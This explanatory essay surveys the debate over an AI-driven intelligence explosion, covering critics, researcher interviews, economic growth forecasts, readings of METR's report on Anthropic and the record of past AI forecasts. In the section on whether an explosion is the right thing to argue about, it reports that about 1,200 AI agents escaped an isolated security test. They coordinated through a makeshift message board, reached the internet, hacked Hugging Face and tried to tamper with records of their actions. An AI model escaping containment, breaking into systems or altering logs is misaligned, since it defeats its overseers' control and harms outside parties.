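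He also argues that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers. He points to a US executive order whose strongest obligations applied to large models above a threshold of computing power. He distrusts predicted dates for human-level AI because researchers have been promising it within a couple of decades since the middle of the 20th century. Such a date is near enough to attract money but far enough away to put off accountability. If investors and governments treat the technology as inevitable, their money helps bring it about, and fewer people ask whether anyone should build it.

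But a claim can be both profitable and true, and the warnings don't come only from companies. Only about five of the September paper's 22 authors work at companies that develop AI. This would not fully reassure O'Sullivan, who also criticises the research groups and donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation. He does credit some of this community's abstract work with clarifying questions about control and long-term risk.

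The paper's proposals also fit his account badly, because mandatory reports, auditors inside companies and limits on progress are the opposite of light regulation. But large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Hinton and colleagues themselves warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company but a favoured one. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, recommended taking a warning from Anthropic seriously without letting it be used as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with China.

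The evidence on distraction is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not make readers less concerned about present harms. But O'Sullivan's complaint is mainly about where governments and funders direct their efforts, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't measure. If the warnings were meant to make executives look like trustworthy guardians, they have failed with the American public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

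His argument is strongest as a reason to check the evidence. The 26% and 80% figures come from Anthropic, which gains from appearing to be ahead. Unless outsiders can examine the data, the public can only trust the company or ignore it.

The subtitle of *AI as Normal Technology* calls it an alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI like a separate species. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). A society can do things no member could do alone, but calling that superintelligence changes the meaning of the word and doesn't settle how fast an intelligence explosion would be, because no society has ever doubled its abilities every few months.

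### Is an explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

In November, the economics blogger Smith (2026) wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he encountered was about whether recursive self-improvement was near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He was increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have. A year earlier, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) had written that asking what a godlike AI would do was like ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills.

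Smith describes the kind of explosion found in Vinge's novels, where AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it crosses a threshold. The September paper allows about 17 months from full automation to a tenfold pace, and even that pace need not produce anything godlike. Someone can dismiss Vinge's scenario and still take the paper's seriously.

There are good reasons not to make safety depend on either picture. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped the limits of a security test. According to the September paper, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained access to the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. None of this required an intelligence explosion. Most Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than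 about AI acting alone, and misuse doesn't require an explosion either.

Reaching agreement about an intelligence explosion could also take too long. Smith describes the dispute between sceptics, who think each further advance requires more resources, and people who cite METR's assessment of Anthropic. He notes that deciding how much of that assessment to believe takes a lot of guesswork. Measures such as isolating risky tests and reporting incidents would be useful whichever side is right.

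One reason to keep debating an explosion is that its speed determines which protections can work. Hinton and colleagues expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so preparations would have to be ready in advance, as in Vinge's hard takeoff. They give the example of AI that designs viruses and vaccines equally quickly. A virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

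## Why do experts' intuitions differ, and whose forecasts have held up?

Experts' estimates of the time left before an intelligence explosion range from months to decades. One reason for the difference may be where the experts work.

### Inside and outside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

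Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make every other risk from AI worse, and 17 feared that laws and institutions would fall behind. Seventeen also described similar paths to this automation, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually completes whole projects without people. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

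Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, most commonly about a shortage of computing power. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the choosing to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even scientists with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, which prepares them poorly for spotting exceptional ideas.

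Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe.

One interviewee, a former researcher at an AI company, thought the split came mainly from first-hand experience. People inside the companies remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and the objections to further progress that turned out to be wrong. Others said that the academics who leave for AI companies are the ones who already believe in rapid progress. Sceptics added that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

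Academics face pressure to be skeptical. AI researchers have broken many promises over the decades, and peer review rewards people who find faults. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Managers at the companies, by contrast, encourage such conversations.

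Whom to believe depends on which explanation is right. If experience causes the split, company researchers know something that academics don't. If self-selection or money causes it, company researchers may agree with one another without being better informed. Interviews at a single point in time can't separate these causes, because each would produce the same pattern. Following researchers who move from a university to a company would help, because it would show whether they change their minds before or after the move.

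The finding that 20 of the 25 participants shared the concern also doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is nonsense were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

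Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. For the charts, including the one showing the split between companies and universities, Anthropic's model Claude did the sorting. The choice of method seems to matter, since the paper's summary reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, but the corresponding chart shows only ten people in that category, with six giving mixed answers.

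### Rapid AI and ordinary growth

A larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found less difference between professions. It surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities.

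All five groups expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. That is only slightly more than the 1.7% to 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict.

The researchers then asked what would happen if AI advanced rapidly and surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person is today. Even so, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

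At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War. Hanson forecasts far faster growth, with the economy doubling every week to every month, even though the economists' scenario already includes research fast enough that many people would call it an explosion.

Economists can accept extreme progress in AI and still expect modest growth if they think the rest of society will be slow to use it. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay adoption. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because of disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how fast AI would improve. The typical differences between groups were also small compared with the differences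 within each group, so you can't tell much about a person's forecast from their profession.

Existing economic models don't resolve the disagreement among experts. Among those that Karger and colleagues review, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in one by Daron Acemoglu, while productivity could grow by more than 18% a year in one by Anton Korinek. Acemoglu models the AI adoption he considers realistic in the near term, and Korinek models an economy in which AI can outperform most workers.

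Economists were also less certain about the rapid-progress scenario, giving a much wider range of possible outcomes for it than for the future they expected. A forecast of 3.5% could come from careful thought about how factories and hospitals adopt technology, or from reluctance to move far from familiar numbers, and nobody can check most of these forecasts for decades.

### Three views in autumn 2026

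*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with claims about speed and scale. People can agree on the direction but disagree about the speed or scale. For example, *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that AI does improve AI but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff.

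In September, Naam (2026) took a similar position in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Naam calculated that the improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If this measure works like the multiplication factor k in Fermi's pile, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would add only 11% to 25% to the progress people make directly.

Naam's reasons, as Smith summarises them, were that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of AI research, and that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Naam also argued that faster progress would require exponentially more money and computing power, and saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Even so, Naam expected AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated it.

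Less than six weeks later, METR cast doubt on the claim about acceleration by reporting that Anthropic's pace had doubled. In November, Naam accepted that METR had found an acceleration but relied on figures from OpenAI and Google. By OpenAI's figures, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete had grown far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Naam also called it irresponsible of Anthropic to make METR remove its most compelling evidence. Other sceptics kept their conclusion after giving up the claim about acceleration. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further step takes more resources than the last.

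Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

Patel cited METR's report and the growing use of AI inside the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on it to over $7,000 within one summer. Their spending shows how much they used AI, but not how much it helped them.

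Progress in mathematics made a deeper impression. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. In the autumn of 2026, it solved in 88 hours one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern because it resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best. Mathematicians want to understand why a statement is true, and a new concept can matter more to them than another proof. An AI company mainly needs to know whether a new method trains better models, and it can find out by trying it. AI that tests thousands of known ideas in new combinations could therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

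Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful mathematical questions. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Another critic, Cindy Wu, pointed out that someone first has to define a measure of progress that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested several measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A harder test would be whether AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

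These measures partly answer Wu, but checking a result in AI research can take much longer than checking a proof. A computer can often verify a proof within hours. A company may have to train one of the largest models to learn whether a new training method works at that scale, and this can take months and a large share of its computing power. AI research could therefore be as checkable as mathematics and still advance more slowly.

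*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion on 27 November between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if AI kept improving AI while computing power and data stayed roughly fixed. An explosion would require these improvements to continue through many factors of ten before running out. Erdil found the evidence insufficient and put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

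These estimates are closer than they may sound. To reach 50%, someone at 20% would need evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, and someone at 10% would need evidence that is nine times as likely. One ambiguous report is unlikely to be that strong, but a few clear measurements could be. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

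Erdil doubts the speed of an intelligence explosion more than its scale. In an earlier paper cited by Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil is also an exception to the pattern in the interviews, because he was a sceptic at a leading AI company and was debating someone who had left one.

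### Different readings of METR's report

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's report with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic would cross it when AI sped up progress to twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The company had told investors it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the report, concluded that it already had.

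Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it compounds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questioned how much of the doubling came from AI. Tadepalli used a model in which progress depends on research labour L and on the computing power C available for experiments:

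progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

If AI doubles a company's research labour, the company has twice as many ideas to test. If it therefore doubles its computing power for experiments too, progress doubles. Without the extra computing power, progress would be only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounted for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR had tentatively put its share at about 80%. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for *training* didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out an effect from computing power for experiments.

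A company can buy more computers to keep up with one doubling of research labour, but it can't double its computing power every few weeks. If AI improved that quickly during an intelligence explosion, experiments would become the bottleneck, which is a reason to take Erdil's doubts about fixed computing power seriously.

People with opposite expectations could both find support in the report. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed was open to several plausible interpretations. METR (2025) had already worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of where experts disagree most about AI-driven acceleration, because experts drew such different conclusions from measurements of AI's research abilities.

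### Forecasts that were too slow

Past forecasts offer another way to judge whose intuitions to trust. In 2022, specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted, among other things, how well AI would do on standard tests by June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later reported that AI specialists had given the actual results a 21.4% chance on MATH, a set of competition problems; 25% on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects; and 43.5% on QuaLITY, which tests the understanding of long texts.

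Superforecasters did worse than the specialists. They had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, compared with the specialists' 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, which may have misled them when AI began to improve unusually fast. The results are weaker evidence than several independent mistakes would be, because one improvement in AI can raise scores on many tests at once.

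Surveys of AI researchers show the same error less consistently. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys by Katja Grace. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. By the time Alexander checked, their estimates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, and they had correctly expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023.

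Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions but mostly different researchers. This time, nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and reached five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027.

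Alexander suspects that many researchers had no model of AI progress and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. A task that seems hard but possible might feel about six years away whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have stayed the same if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and moved six years later if they always gave the same number of years. The median milestone moved three years, halfway between, so some of the success of the 2016 forecasts was probably luck.

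The effect of question wording supports this suspicion. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median answer for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the median answers were 77 years apart, a larger gap than the one between most of today's optimists and sceptics.

Only 45 of the 740 researchers in the second survey had answered the first, so the surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round of a newer project that can show this. In that round, a panel of experts and superforecasters updated answers it had first given in the summer of 2025.

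The largest error was in mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In the 2022 survey, the forecast moved 29 years earlier, to 2037. That was still 11 years too late, since AI had done it by 2026.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Older forecasts often erred the other way, expecting progress too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In a paper the same year, Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century.

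Working closely on the technology did not prevent such mistakes. Geoffrey Hinton had helped invent the methods that made AI good at recognising images. In 2016, he advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists, whose job involves more than reading scans.

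The 2016 survey also contained dates that were too early. Researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. AI had done neither when Alexander graded the survey. In November 2026, Erdil still listed folding laundry at roughly human speed as something robots would achieve the following year.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome |
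|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1958 | by 1968 | 1997 |
| Machines can do any human work | 1965 | by 1985 | not by 2026 |
| AI folds laundry as well as the best humans | 2016 | about 2021 | missed |
| AI writes a high school history essay | 2016 | 2023 | 2023 |
| AI writes a high school history essay | 2022 | 2025 | 2023 |
| AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | 2016 | 2066 | by 2026 |
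| AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | 2022 | 2037 | by 2026 |

In the past decade, experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on tests, text and mathematics, and overestimated it on physical tasks and whole occupations. Open Philanthropy found a related pattern in an earlier forecasting tournament, where participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

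The pattern has exceptions. Chess has clear rules, yet Simon and Newell's forecast was almost thirty years too early. An Epoch AI review found that forecasters overshot in some of their predictions for 2025. But according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, forecasters expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned that year.

Experts have also been bad at predicting which tasks AI would master first. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it mastered the history essay sooner. This matters because an intelligence explosion would start with one job, AI research, and experts have shown little ability to predict whether AI will master a given job early or late.

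Famous quotations are a poor sample of past forecasts. People remember Simon's prediction because a distinguished scientist was badly wrong, but they rarely quote a researcher who answered 2066 on a questionnaire. Inside AI companies, people may instead remember the sceptics who were wrong. Surveys and tournaments are fairer samples because they record every answer.

### From test scores to an explosion

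Forecasts that extend trends have held up fairly well in recent years. One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 planned on AI's time horizon doubling every four months, and thought it would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, in the spring of 2027. In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, slightly ahead of this schedule, although METR measured this on different tasks.

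Such successes count heavily against people who expected AI to stall, but they barely help to decide between steady growth and an explosion. Suppose someone thinks AI progress is equally likely to stall soon, to continue on its present trend, or to continue for a while and then explode. Suppose also that the next test results fall exactly on the trend, which had a 10% chance of happening if progress was about to stall and a 60% chance in each of the other two cases. The person should then lower the chance of a stall from 33% to about 8% and raise each of the others to about 46%, which leaves an explosion just as likely as steady growth.

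Test scores also can't settle a disagreement about what the tests measure. Epoch AI notes that forecasters who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to predict higher scores than those who expect it later. But someone can predict both high scores and a late date if they think tests leave out much of what human work requires. Epoch AI sees this view of the tests as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and the company Mechanize. If the scores come out as high as both expected, neither has a reason to change their mind.

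Predictions of how much AI speeds up AI research would be a better test, because an explosion depends directly on that effect, but there are few so far. The *AI 2027* team made one of the most explicit, and its August 2026 model underestimated the speed-up that the team later calculated from METR's report. If that calculation is right, AI accelerated research sooner than even people expecting an explosion had predicted. But if Tadepalli is right about the computing power for experiments, much of their surprise came from crediting AI with work that extra computers had done.
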